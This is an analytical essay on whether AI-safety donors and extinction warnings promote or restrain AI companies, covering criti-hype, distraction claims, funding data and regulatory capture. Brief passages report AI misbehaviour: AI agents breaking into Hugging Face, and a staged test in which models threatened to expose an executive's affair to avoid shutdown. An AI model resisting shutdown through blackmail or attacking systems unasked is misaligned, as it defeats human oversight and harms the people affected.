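The charge that extinction warnings promote the AI industry is probably the one most people have heard. In March 2023, *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) already listed accusations that people who raised AI risk, above all Elon Musk, did so to increase sales or win the technical race. In May 2026, the BBC ran an article called "Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them". Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes a passage from it in which Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, calls the warnings "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". The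 AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, makes a similar argument about talk of AGI. In its account, chatbots were brilliant marketing because they seemed to prove that much bigger advances were close.

Several writers explicitly allege that AI companies have a cynical motive for their warnings. Bode, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, says the companies trick a lazy press into repeating doomsday stories, and expects them to do this more as they try to justify their valuations before going public. Olson (2026), in *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch". Newport, a computer scientist, complains in *Dear AI Companies* about what he calls "doom trolling". He thinks these companies could build and sell useful products without talking about existential harm, so he regards the warnings as a choice.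 He asks them to behave like ordinary consumer companies by explaining the benefits of their tools and justifying the costs.

The accusation was loudest in September 2026, after Coxon's resignation. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Axios reported that many people saw this as either a communications disaster or calculated fear marketing, with Anthropic's share sale only weeks away. It would be very strange marketing, because Hubinger was telling prospective shareholders that the company didn't know how to control what it was trying to build. Investors bought the shares anyway, but the company's fast growth explains their enthusiasm at least as well as his warning does.

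Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, offered a version of the promotion argument that doesn't assume anyone is acting cynically. In 2021 he coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that depends on and adds to the hype about the technology it attacks. A critic takes a company's exaggerated claims at face value, warns of terrible consequences, and so spreads the exaggeration. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) applies the idea to emotion AI, software that supposedly reads people's feelings. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act focused on mass emotional manipulation, a worry that makes most sense if the software works as advertised. Campaigners then shifted the focus to the harm such software does in practice. The paper calls the first kind of concern "wishful worries" and the second "actual agonies".

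This example has nothing to do with extinction or safety donors, and it suggests that anybody who criticises AI can fall into criti-hype. It also shows that a warning is criti-hype only if the claims it relies on are false, so calling a warning criti-hype can't be an argument that the warning is wrong.

The assumption was easier to make a few years ago, when Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, and Bender wrote *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* for Scientific American. They compared language models to "enormous Magic 8 Balls", after the toy that gives random answers to questions. Since then, OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face. A warning that AI systems might attack computers without anyone asking them to is no longer hype, even if the people giving it profit from it. Extinction is a much larger claim, and it remains a forecast.

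Some critics of the industry dislike the hype argument for a different reason. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, define hype as promising that a tool can do something it can't. They argue that hardly any problem would go away if all the hype vanished. One of their examples is the US State Department's use of AI to find foreign students whose visas it can cancel over their speech. Errors don't defeat the purpose, because people keep quiet when they know that the system makes mistakes and that anyone could be next.

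Blix and Glimmer's main example is work. When a company says AI will soon replace programmers or paralegals, the claim promotes the company to investors and threatens those workers. Employers can use the threat to hold down wages even if the tool does the job badly. Blix and Glimmer compare this to fast fashion, which took over much of the market with clothes that were somewhat worse and a lot cheaper. Calling the claim hype warns investors that they may be making a mistake, but it does little to help the workers.

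This also suggests a more convincing version of the promotion charge than the one about extinction. It's hard to imagine anyone buying software because it might kill everyone, but a manager might well buy it because it could replace half the staff. Olson seems to observe the same thing when she writes that extinction talk has become passé and that Altman and his peers now point to other dangers, to the detriment of industries that people think AI will disrupt. If fear does sell AI, it is probably fear about jobs, and safety donors mainly fund work on other risks.

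### What technology executives have said

If talk of extinction were good for business, the people with the most AI to sell should be the keenest to spread it. Their public statements up to the end of 2024 show close to the opposite:

- Satya Nadella of Microsoft told Wired in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast".
- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, answered "more hysterical".
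- Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chairman, called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped in 2018, and in 2023 said AI tools were much more likely to save us than destroy us.
- Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose company has perhaps gained more from the boom than any other, compared AI to a microwave oven in a New Yorker profile published in November 2023.
- Tim Cook of Apple, asked about extinction in June 2023, called for regulation and didn't answer the question.

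Sundar Pichai of Google came closer to a warning when he told 60 Minutes that humanity might one day lose control of the technology. Microsoft's chief technology officer signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction in May 2023. But Musk was the only serving head of one of the largest technology companies who had said explicitly that AI threatens humanity's existence.

This is good evidence against a conspiracy of the whole industry, but weaker evidence against the narrower charge that companies specialising in frontier AI use the warnings to promote themselves. The executives who do warn of extinction run such companies: Altman at OpenAI, Dario Amodei at Anthropic and Demis Hassabis at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic began with no revenue and had to persuade investors and scarce researchers that they were working on the most important technology in history. Microsoft and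 Apple never had to do that, and Nvidia can profit from other people's excitement about AI even if Huang doesn't warn of extinction.

The fear is older than these companies, which makes it unlikely that they invented it to sell products. Altman's blog post came before OpenAI existed, and Torres dates the underlying beliefs to the early 1990s. At least one executive with a great deal at stake also thought alarm about AI was bad for business. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014, hoping to get him to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world by pushing into AI.

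Altman's changing statements are the critics' best evidence. He warned of extinction in 2015, when OpenAI was an idea in need of money and staff, and was still saying "We face existential risk" in 2023, as Olson recalls. In November 2023, with ChatGPT a huge success, he said he didn't think we were all going to go extinct. In his September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age", the only specific downside was disruption to jobs. The warnings faded as the company came closer to profit and had more to lose from regulation, as one would expect if he had used the fear while it was useful.

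Altman's change in tone may have a more innocent explanation. He may have changed his mind as he watched the technology develop, or his lawyers and investors may have asked him to be careful. The timing is also a problem for the critics' usual version of the promotion charge. If fear sells the product, he should have become more alarming once he had a product to sell. His record fits better with the idea that fear helped OpenAI recruit and raise money early on than with the idea that fear sells subscriptions. His tone changed again in September 2026, when he endorsed Amodei's call for slower development.

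Amodei softened his tone too. In October 2024 he published a 14,000-word essay on how well AI could turn out, partly to answer his reputation as a doomer, which he evidently didn't see as an asset. Capital Brief's opinion article *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* describes founders who seem baffled that the public took their warnings at face value. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that people inside the laboratories, who work with unreleased models and spend their weekends discussing them, hold these fears sincerely. Outsiders who hear the warnings from companies spending hundreds of billions on AI suspect hypocrisy or marketing. If the warnings are marketing, they aren't working very well on the public, though they may still work on investors.

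### Distraction as a strategy, and as a side effect

The most direct accusation of deliberate distraction comes from AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, starts with a December 1953 meeting at New York's Plaza Hotel, where cigarette executives decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. Other industries copied them. He says AI executives are doing something new by turning attention from present harms toward much larger future ones, since even the nuclear industry never advertised its own capacity for catastrophe.

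His evidence is mostly a sequence of events. American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 didn't list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In the spring of 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, executives signed two open letters warning of catastrophe. By September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had repeated the words of the second letter and praised the voluntary rules AI companies had accepted in the United States. Some months later, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

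Von der Leyen could have wanted a weaker Act for reasons unrelated to extinction, such as worry about Europe's competitiveness. Kayser-Bril also stresses that no executive who signed the first letter, which called for a pause, then paused. But a person can sincerely want everyone to stop together and be unwilling to stop alone. Kayser-Bril says the executives may have agreed on the strategy in a secret meeting, but more likely they saw that the story worked and pushed ahead. The second explanation is plausible, and it accuses the executives of opportunism rather than of inventing the fear.

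In Scientific American, Hanna and Bender also accused corporate labs of deliberately misdirecting regulators with pseudoscientific reports that justify the labs' "posturing", and urged the public not to fall for the "maneuver". The harms they say are neglected include discrimination in housing and health care, deepfake pornography and software that cheats workers of wages. These harms, like wrongful arrests caused by face-recognition errors, occur whether or not AI could ever threaten humanity.

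A second AlgorithmWatch paper, Müller and Spielkamp's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, is mostly about effects. It criticises a calculation common among longtermists. If extinction would prevent a trillion future lives, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth ten billion lives on average, more than everyone now alive. Nothing that helps only present people can match that, so Müller and Spielkamp argue that concern for present people can't coexist with concern about extinction while priorities are set this way. They add that the probabilities are personal judgements, since nobody has observed a long series of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency.

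They are right about the arithmetic, and about how much it depends on a guess. But Coefficient Giving, the largest safety funder, doesn't treat the arithmetic as settling everything, since it still funds global health and farm animal welfare. And someone who shares Hubinger's estimate has reason for alarm even without counting future generations, because a 10% chance of losing eight billion people is 800 million deaths on average. The underlying disagreement is over whether 10% is a sensible estimate. People who think the risk is negligible will see any attention to it as a distraction, and people who think it is 10% will see much else in AI policy that way.

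Müller and Spielkamp also say that longtermist ethics "conveniently focuses on risks that don't threaten current business models". On this view, either AI stays under control and companies keep their profits, or it doesn't and profits no longer matter. This leaves out the cases in between, such as an AI system that escapes from a test and attacks another company, which does its developer real damage without ending the world.

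### The Horizon fellows

Politico's October 2023 report, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, is the best-known evidence that donors steered lawmakers. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group of Horizon fellows. A year later, Senator Chuck Schumer's three closest allies on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow, in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, had come straight from OpenAI.

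Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that a focus on existential dangers would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said that Congress has a very short attention span for technology, so it may pass one AI law and move on, leaving whatever that law omits to wait for years. Their arguments did not depend on donors being insincere, although Venkatasubramanian did call the focus on cataclysm close to "fearmongering". Both also worried that licensing rules would entrench the leading companies.

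Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, said it was misguided to think that financial interests motivated the organisation. Remco Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, said it neither screened applicants for belief in long-term risks nor assigned them to particular offices. However, in a document from August 2022, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said it valued ideological diversity. Horizon's page no longer has that wording.

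Placing fellows in congressional offices is a plausible way to influence legislation, and the conflict of interest is real even if nobody lost sight of present harms. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows shouldn't work on issues where their funder has policy interests. But the report doesn't show what the fellows changed. Senator Todd Young's spokesperson said the fellow in his office worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. A fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee mostly worked on a law about semiconductors. AlgorithmWatch cites the fellow in Senator Martin Heinrich's office as proof of direct influence, but neither it nor Politico compared the AI bills from offices with Horizon fellows to those from similar offices without them.

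The government doesn't seem to have neglected present harms in the following months. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued the same month as Politico's report, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and had warned that talk of hypothetical harms shifts legislative attention, called the order "quite comprehensive". Between June and November 2023, members of Congress from both parties introduced bills on privacy, workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference. However, most bills never become law, and President Trump later revoked the order.

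The British government's AI Safety Summit, in November 2023, is better evidence for the critics. Three of its four roundtables on risks concerned catastrophic ones, and the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that other processes already dealt with those problems and that an international meeting should concentrate on global risks. That explanation is reasonable, but ministers still spent most of their time at the summit on catastrophic risks.

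### Testing distraction on individuals

Warnings of extinction distract from present harms only if they attract attention, draw it away from those harms rather than from an unrelated subject, and leave people less protected as a result. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) goes through such links one by one and finds several doubtful. For example, critics attribute hype and investment to talk of extinction, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. The paper also points out that rules against current harms might reduce existential risk too.

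In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction reduces people's concern about present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which stops researchers from choosing a favourable test after seeing the results. Some participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about existential risk. Others read about AI's immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing consistent between groups.

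Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be. The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines, in points on the rating scale. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the P values because they tested many hypotheses. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
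|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
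| Seriousness of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Seriousness of immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of existential harm. If they also distracted people from immediate harms, the effects on immediate harms should be negative, but six of the seven are positive. The one negative effect, in Study 2, is fairly large and only just misses significance. Study 3 repeated the test with a larger sample and didn't find this drop. A rough calculation from the reported figures puts the Study 3 effect between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, which makes a drop like the one in Study 2 unlikely.

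Ratings can't fully test the distraction claim, though, because a participant can give every harm a high score, whereas distraction is supposed to happen because attention is scarce. Giving people a fixed sum to divide among causes, or one letter to send to Congress, would be a harder test. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, not to years of coverage, and they took place in 2024, before the burst of alarm in 2026.

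The experiments also do not cover institutions. Voters can worry about several things at once, but a Senate committee with time for one AI hearing has to choose a subject. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open questions about agenda-setting, funding and the attention of regulators. It contrasts them with the work of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

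Some safety campaigners have concluded that present harms are a better subject for their campaigns than extinction. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its potential concerns about AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper by foundation staff and others, tested messages on 1,063 people. It reports that concern rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health, and that extinction messages haven't produced lasting mobilisation. Campaigners who act on these findings will use AI safety funding to draw attention to the present harms that critics say such funding obscures.

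### Searches and grants

Data on Google searches and foundation grants don't show present harms losing attention or money to extinction risk after the spring of 2023, when extinction first became a big news story. Searches for algorithmic bias, AI ethics and copyright all rose, while searches for lethal autonomous weapons fell. In a simple statistical model that controls for general interest in AI, more searches about existential risk were associated with slightly fewer searches about copyright and slightly more about the Algorithmic Justice League, with no clear effect for most other topics. The model is weak evidence because it assumes that nothing else drove both kinds of search, which is almost certainly false.

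Grants to critics of the industry also grew:

| Donor | Recipient | Earlier grant | Grant in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Foundation | Algorithmic Justice League | $0.57 million over five years (2021) | $1.33 million over three years |
| Ford Foundation | DAIR | $1.00 million over three years (2021) | $1.10 million over two years |
| MacArthur Foundation | AI for the People | $0.20 million (2021) | $0.35 million over two years |

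In November 2023 ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. Warnings of extinction didn't stop this funding, but they may have reduced it, or increased it by making AI in general look urgent. Nobody can tell which from a list of grants, and grants made in 2023 may reflect decisions from before the warnings.

The difference in funding is a stronger point for the critics. Müller and Spielkamp cite $336 million from Open Philanthropy for AI safety research, against the $2.1 million that Ford gave DAIR in the two grants above. The gap doesn't prove that safety research took money from work like DAIR's, since Moskovitz and Tuna wouldn't necessarily have funded DAIR if they had never heard of existential risk. But researchers choose their subjects partly by where the jobs are. A computer science student deciding in 2023 between auditing face-recognition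 systems and testing models for signs of deception would have found far more money for the second. If distraction has done lasting damage, it may well have been through the career choices of young researchers, which neither the experiments nor the lists of grants cover.

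## Whether the two charges can both be true

Accelerationists say safety philanthropy hurts the AI industry, and AI-ethics critics say it helps. Stated that simply, the charges can't both be true, but each combines claims about what the donors want, what they pay for, and what happens as a result.

| | Accelerationist charge | AI-ethics charge |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | To restrain AI, out of fear or a wish for control | To profit from AI companies, or to see superintelligence built by the right people |
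| Means | Alarm about catastrophe | Alarm about catastrophe |
| Effect | Laws that slow American AI | Richer and better protected AI companies, and neglect of present harms |

Both camps agree that AI safety work spreads alarm, so evidence of alarm can't settle the dispute between them. Anthropic once ran a staged test in which AI models at a made-up company threatened to reveal an executive's affair so that he wouldn't shut them down. A member of the company's alignment-science team later said the point was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted on Willison's blog, 2026). An accelerationist will see an attempt to alarm legislators, while an AI-ethics critic will see a company advertising how cunning its product is. The remark fits equally well with a researcher who thinks the danger is real and is tired of people ignoring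 it.

The charges contradict each other only if they attribute opposite motives to the same people or claim opposite effects on the same firms. Both could be partly true in several ways, because many donors and companies have been involved over a decade. Donors may differ in their motives, philanthropy may restrain some firms and promote others, its effects may differ from what donors intend, or the two charges may apply to different years. Each of these explanations works to some extent, but each requires at least one camp to give up part of its claim.

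### Sincere donors and opportunist firms

The best-known way to reconcile the two charges is much older than the dispute. Bruce Yandle, an economist who was then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, set it out in 1983 in *Bootleggers and Baptists*. As an academic, he had collected examples of absurdly expensive regulations and assumed that regulators needed lessons in economics. In 1976 he joined the federal Council on Wage and Price Stability, where he reviewed other agencies' proposed rules. He found that many regulators already knew quite a bit of economics, and that people from the regulated industries didn't always oppose the costly rules and sometimes feared he would get rid of them.

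Yandle concluded that firms often want regulation because it can protect them from competition and new technology. His example was laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers like them because they remove legal competition for a day. The two groups needn't conspire or even like each other. The Baptists give politicians a reason they can repeat in public, and the bootleggers quietly spend some of their expected profits on politics.

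Sixteen years later, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle added a detail that matters for AI. Bootleggers want less competition, so they support closing the shops on Sunday, but they wouldn't support a ban on Sunday drinking, as Baptists might. The theory therefore predicts which form of a rule the firms will back. One of his cases was the Clean Air Act of 1977, which required every new coal-fired power plant to install costly scrubbers to clean its smoke, even if it burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did the producers of dirty coal, because plants that burned clean coal now had to buy the same equipment as plants that burned theirs.

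Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, applied the idea to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). His firm invests in start-ups, so he has an interest in the matter too. His Baptists sincerely believe that AI might kill everyone. His Bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of government-approved AI vendors, protected from start-ups and open-source rivals. He thinks the Bootleggers usually win, and cites the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which reformers hoped would put an end to banks that were "too big to fail". He says the same banks are now much larger. He repeated the comparison on his firm's podcast the following month (Fortune, 2023).

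If he is right, both charges can be true. Donors sincerely want to restrain AI and pay to raise alarm about it, and the companies use that alarm to protect themselves. But the donors would then be unwittingly helping the companies, so AI-ethics critics would have to give up the claim that people like Moskovitz fund safety work for profit. Accelerationists would also have to give up the claim that the donors get what they want, because the biggest companies would end up stronger.

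Andreessen also said that apparent Baptists who draw a salary or receive grants "to foster AI panic" are really Bootleggers. This stretches Yandle's term too far. A bootlegger profits from the law itself, whereas a think-tank researcher earns her salary while the law is still being debated, and might lose it if the law passes and the donor moves on. She may have a reason to exaggerate the danger, but she has no particular reason to want rules that keep out competitors.

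Andreessen also borrowed the promotion argument in his June 2023 essay, so one of the best-known accelerationist essays already contained a good part of the AI-ethics charge. John von Neumann reportedly said of Robert Oppenheimer's guilt about the atomic bomb that some people "confess guilt to claim credit for the sin". Andreessen thinks this explains why people who build and fund AI also warn about it.

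### Start-ups lose and incumbents gain

Both charges may also be true because "the industry" includes both winners and losers. Suppose AI companies sell $100 billion of services a year and Anthropic has 30% of the market. A new rule shrinks the market by a fifth but drives out enough rivals to raise Anthropic's share to 40%. Anthropic's sales rise from $30 billion to $32 billion, while everyone else's fall from $70 billion to $48 billion. An accelerationist who looks at total sales and an AI-ethics critic who looks at Anthropic's sales would both be right about the rule's effect.

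Yandle's later article gives a real example of this. In the early 1990s the timber company Weyerhaeuser restricted logging on 320,000 acres to comply with rules protecting the northern spotted owl. The same rules also closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging. Lumber prices soared, and Weyerhaeuser's quarterly earnings rose 81% from a year earlier.

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held the company principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups, according to Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. A few weeks later he blamed effective altruist billionaires for turning the public against AI. Sacks has therefore accused much the same network of both restraining the industry and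 helping one of its leading companies to dominate it.

The first replies did little to settle the dispute. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys", but his venture capital firm had invested in the company. In a statement on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership, Amodei agreed with Vice President Vance that AI should do as much good and as little harm as possible, a goal Sacks could also have endorsed.

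Amodei gave a better reply in August 2026. Gavin Baker, an investor, had said on a podcast co-hosted by Sacks that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense", and Sacks repeated the capture charge. Amodei responded that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier developers and give smaller competitors an advantage (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*). Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies whose revenue or training spending is below a set threshold, and others apply only to the most capable models. He also said he wanted to leave room for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

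This is a good answer for a small start-up below the threshold, which has nothing to comply with. It's less reassuring for a company about to cross the threshold, or for an open-weight developer whose model is capable enough for the rules to cover it. A leading company probably worries more about those rivals than about tiny ones. Whether the exemptions protect competition depends on the text of each bill.

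Kahn sides mostly with Amodei. He points out that large restaurant chains find food-safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. So a rule can favour big firms somewhat without creating a cartel. The comparison favours his argument a little, because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model. Amodei says that AI tends to concentrate economic power because it needs so much computing. But that also makes it harder to blame regulation for the concentration, since a handful of companies might dominate AI without any rules.

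Sacks predicts harm to the country as well as to start-ups. He says that a "DMV for AI", named after the American motor-vehicle offices known for long queues, would leave AI models waiting for approval and handicap the United States against China. But Anthropic releases new frontier models every few months, so it would often have to wait too. Delays bad enough to give China the lead would be a strange thing for Anthropic to want. If the delays mostly held up Anthropic's rivals, at least one leading American developer would continue at close to full speed, which would weaken the argument about China.

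AI-ethics critics concede less here, since some of them already worry that licensing would entrench the leading companies. But they can no longer say that alarm about extinction helps AI companies in general, because it would help a few companies at the expense of the others, including some whose executives have dismissed the warnings.

### One shareholding and two rules

A shareholder's interest in regulation also depends on the rule. A charity that owned 0.8% of a company worth $965 billion would hold shares worth about $7.7 billion. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, and 0.8% is Forbes's upper bound for the stake that Moskovitz and Tuna moved to a nonprofit.

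- A pause on training that cuts the company's value by 40% costs the charity about $3.1 billion.
- A licensing rule that shuts out rivals and adds 10% to the company's value earns the charity about $0.8 billion.

The same holding gives the charity a reason to oppose the pause and support the licensing rule. Saying only that a donor "has a financial interest in AI regulation" leaves out the most important part, which is whether the donor would gain or lose from a particular rule. Investors have valued Anthropic more highly since May, which makes both the potential loss and the potential gain larger, but the charity would still lose from the pause and gain from the licensing rule.

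Donors who fund general alarm don't get to choose the rule, however. Suppose the charity pays for a campaign that will lead to one of these two laws, and the chance that it turns out to be the pause is *p*. The expected change in the value of its shares is then

−0.4*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.1 − 0.5*p*

This is zero when *p* is 0.2. If the charity cared only about its portfolio, it should stay away from the campaign whenever the chance of a pause is above one in five. The 40% and the 10% are invented, and other guesses would move the threshold. Still, for a shareholder who cares only about profit, frightening legislators and hoping they write a law that suits Anthropic looks like a poor investment compared with hiring a lobbyist to ask for a particular clause.

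But a charity isn't supposed to care only about its portfolio. If its directors believe that a pause would make human extinction even slightly less likely, they might think it worth $3.1 billion. An outsider can infer from the shares which way any bias would push, but not how strong it is. An outsider would learn much more from what the charity does when its beliefs conflict with its financial interest in the shares.

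### Good intentions with the wrong results

Donors might also sincerely want to restrain the industry but end up promoting it. Gebru's complaint that effective altruism speeds up the race to build dangerous systems fits this pattern, as does a complaint from people who fear AI more than most donors do.

In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) wrote that, after many years of weighing what companies say, he thought Anthropic's leaders "aren't faking it". He also described a debate in which Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, accepted that Anthropic's staff are worried but called the company's mission hypocritical. Shapira argued that a company known for taking the danger seriously makes it look acceptable for anybody to build AI. Shapira may well be right, in which case some of the benefit goes to rivals that have never mentioned extinction.

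Baker complained that Amodei's warnings had fed hostility to AI, which has stirred up opposition to data centres and made business harder for AI companies. Amodei instead blamed "a crisis of trust" and said the industry hadn't yet delivered on its big promises to benefit the world. Whoever is right about the cause, Baker's complaint is hard to reconcile with Sacks's, because if fear is bad for AI companies, it was a bad strategy for Anthropic. The two complaints are compatible only if Anthropic tried to profit from fear and miscalculated, or if it gains more from keeping out rivals than it loses from the hostility.

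Both charges can be true if donors intend to restrain the AI industry but end up promoting it. Most of the usual evidence is then less useful, because if donors often cause the opposite of what they intend, their shareholdings, marriages and grant descriptions are weak evidence of the results. An AI-ethics critic would have to show the effect directly, by finding investment, customers or recruits that AI companies wouldn't have had without the warnings. An accelerationist who accepts that the warnings promote the industry overall has a bigger problem, because the donors are then no threat to American growth.

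### Early money and later money

Both charges may be true, but of different periods. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Tallinn and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, which gives some support to the AI-ethics critics' charge that safety philanthropy promotes the industry. In later years donors funded campaigns and policy work meant to restrain companies like these, which fits the accelerationists' charge.

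The two charges can't be neatly assigned to separate periods, because the periods overlap too much. Open Philanthropy was already paying for policy research in Washington two years before Moskovitz invested in Anthropic. The donors presumably saw no change of course, since they thought throughout, perhaps mistakenly, that it was sensible to support careful developers and study the dangers at the same time.

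If both charges are true, each camp would also have to give up part of its argument. Accelerationists would have to stop describing the donors as lifelong enemies of AI, and might even have reason to thank them for helping to start two of America's leading AI companies. AI-ethics critics would have to accept that much of their charge is about what the donors did in the past. A donor who helped start a laboratory and now pays people to restrain it is doing, if belatedly, roughly what a critic of that laboratory should want.

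Anthropic's growing wealth makes the periods even harder to separate. In February 2026 Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares. Transformer calculated soon afterwards that the founders' pledges to charity were worth $37.8 billion, nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving had given away in its history. The pledges are worth far more now. If much of that money goes to AI safety, efforts to restrain AI companies will depend on Anthropic's success.

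### Bass's feedback loop

Kevin Bass thinks this has already happened. In a post on X on 14 September 2026, Bass (2026) called for a congressional investigation of what he named the Anthropic Network. The post had nearly five million views when Protos wrote about it. He describes a loop, which goes roughly like this:

1. Moskovitz's Anthropic shares sit in Good Ventures, which funds METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models, and the Tarbell Center, which funds journalism about AI.
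2. Tarbell's stories frighten the public, and METR offers evaluation as the remedy.
3. The fear creates hype for Anthropic's models and raises the prospect of regulatory capture.
4. Anthropic's value rises, so Good Ventures has more to spend on METR and Tarbell.

Bass makes both charges in the post. Bass spends most of it arguing that alarm about AI makes Anthropic richer, but warns near the end that Anthropic may spread hysteria "until American AI slows down and China wins".

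Bass's worry about dependence is reasonable, since a grantee that evaluates a company is in an awkward position when its funder's wealth depends on that company's value. But he overstates the connection. He says METR is on Anthropic's payroll, though METR takes no money from AI companies and says nobody has ever paid it for an assessment that identifies a company. He also says the shares make up most of Good Ventures' portfolio. Even if Good Ventures holds them, which no outsider has confirmed, they would make up only about 43% of the total when their $7.7 billion is added to the $10.1 billion in its latest available tax filing.

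Moskovitz replies that he gets no personal benefit, and Berger replies that the shares didn't go to Coefficient Giving. Neither reply addresses the loop, which doesn't depend on personal gain and would work just as well if Coefficient Giving only recommended grants that somebody else paid for.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that frightening stories raised the share price. Bass points out that the stake grew from $500 million to $7.7 billion in about 16 months, but Anthropic's sales were also growing fast. According to Kahn's newsletter, its annual revenue rate had reached $65 billion by August 2026, more than seven times the rate at the end of 2025, partly because of demand for its coding tools. That growth alone explains much of the rise in the stake's value.

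The small size of Tarbell's grants is not enough reason to dismiss Bass. Coefficient Giving's two awards to Tarbell came to $3.7 million, or 0.05% of the shareholder's $7.7 billion stake. If Tarbell's articles raised Anthropic's value by that percentage, the shareholder would get the money back. Nobody could detect a gain that small, or rule out an equally small loss caused by a reader who decided not to buy Claude or a legislator who decided to vote for strict limits. The loop is therefore possible, but the arithmetic gives no reason to think it exists.

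Bass's two charges also undermine each other. He says the loop amplifies itself and that Anthropic can't turn it off. But if the alarm slows American AI, it slows Anthropic too. The shares fall, the foundation has less to give, and the alarm weakens, which is negative feedback. Bass would need a further argument to show that the loop could keep making Anthropic richer while the campaign cripples American AI for long. He might coherently say that Anthropic gains until some tipping point and then loses along with everybody else, but he would have to say roughly where that point is.

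### When every outcome counts as proof

In his 2023 essay, Andreessen complained that warnings of extinction are unscientific and asked what would falsify them. Critics who combine the two charges should also have to say what would falsify their claim.

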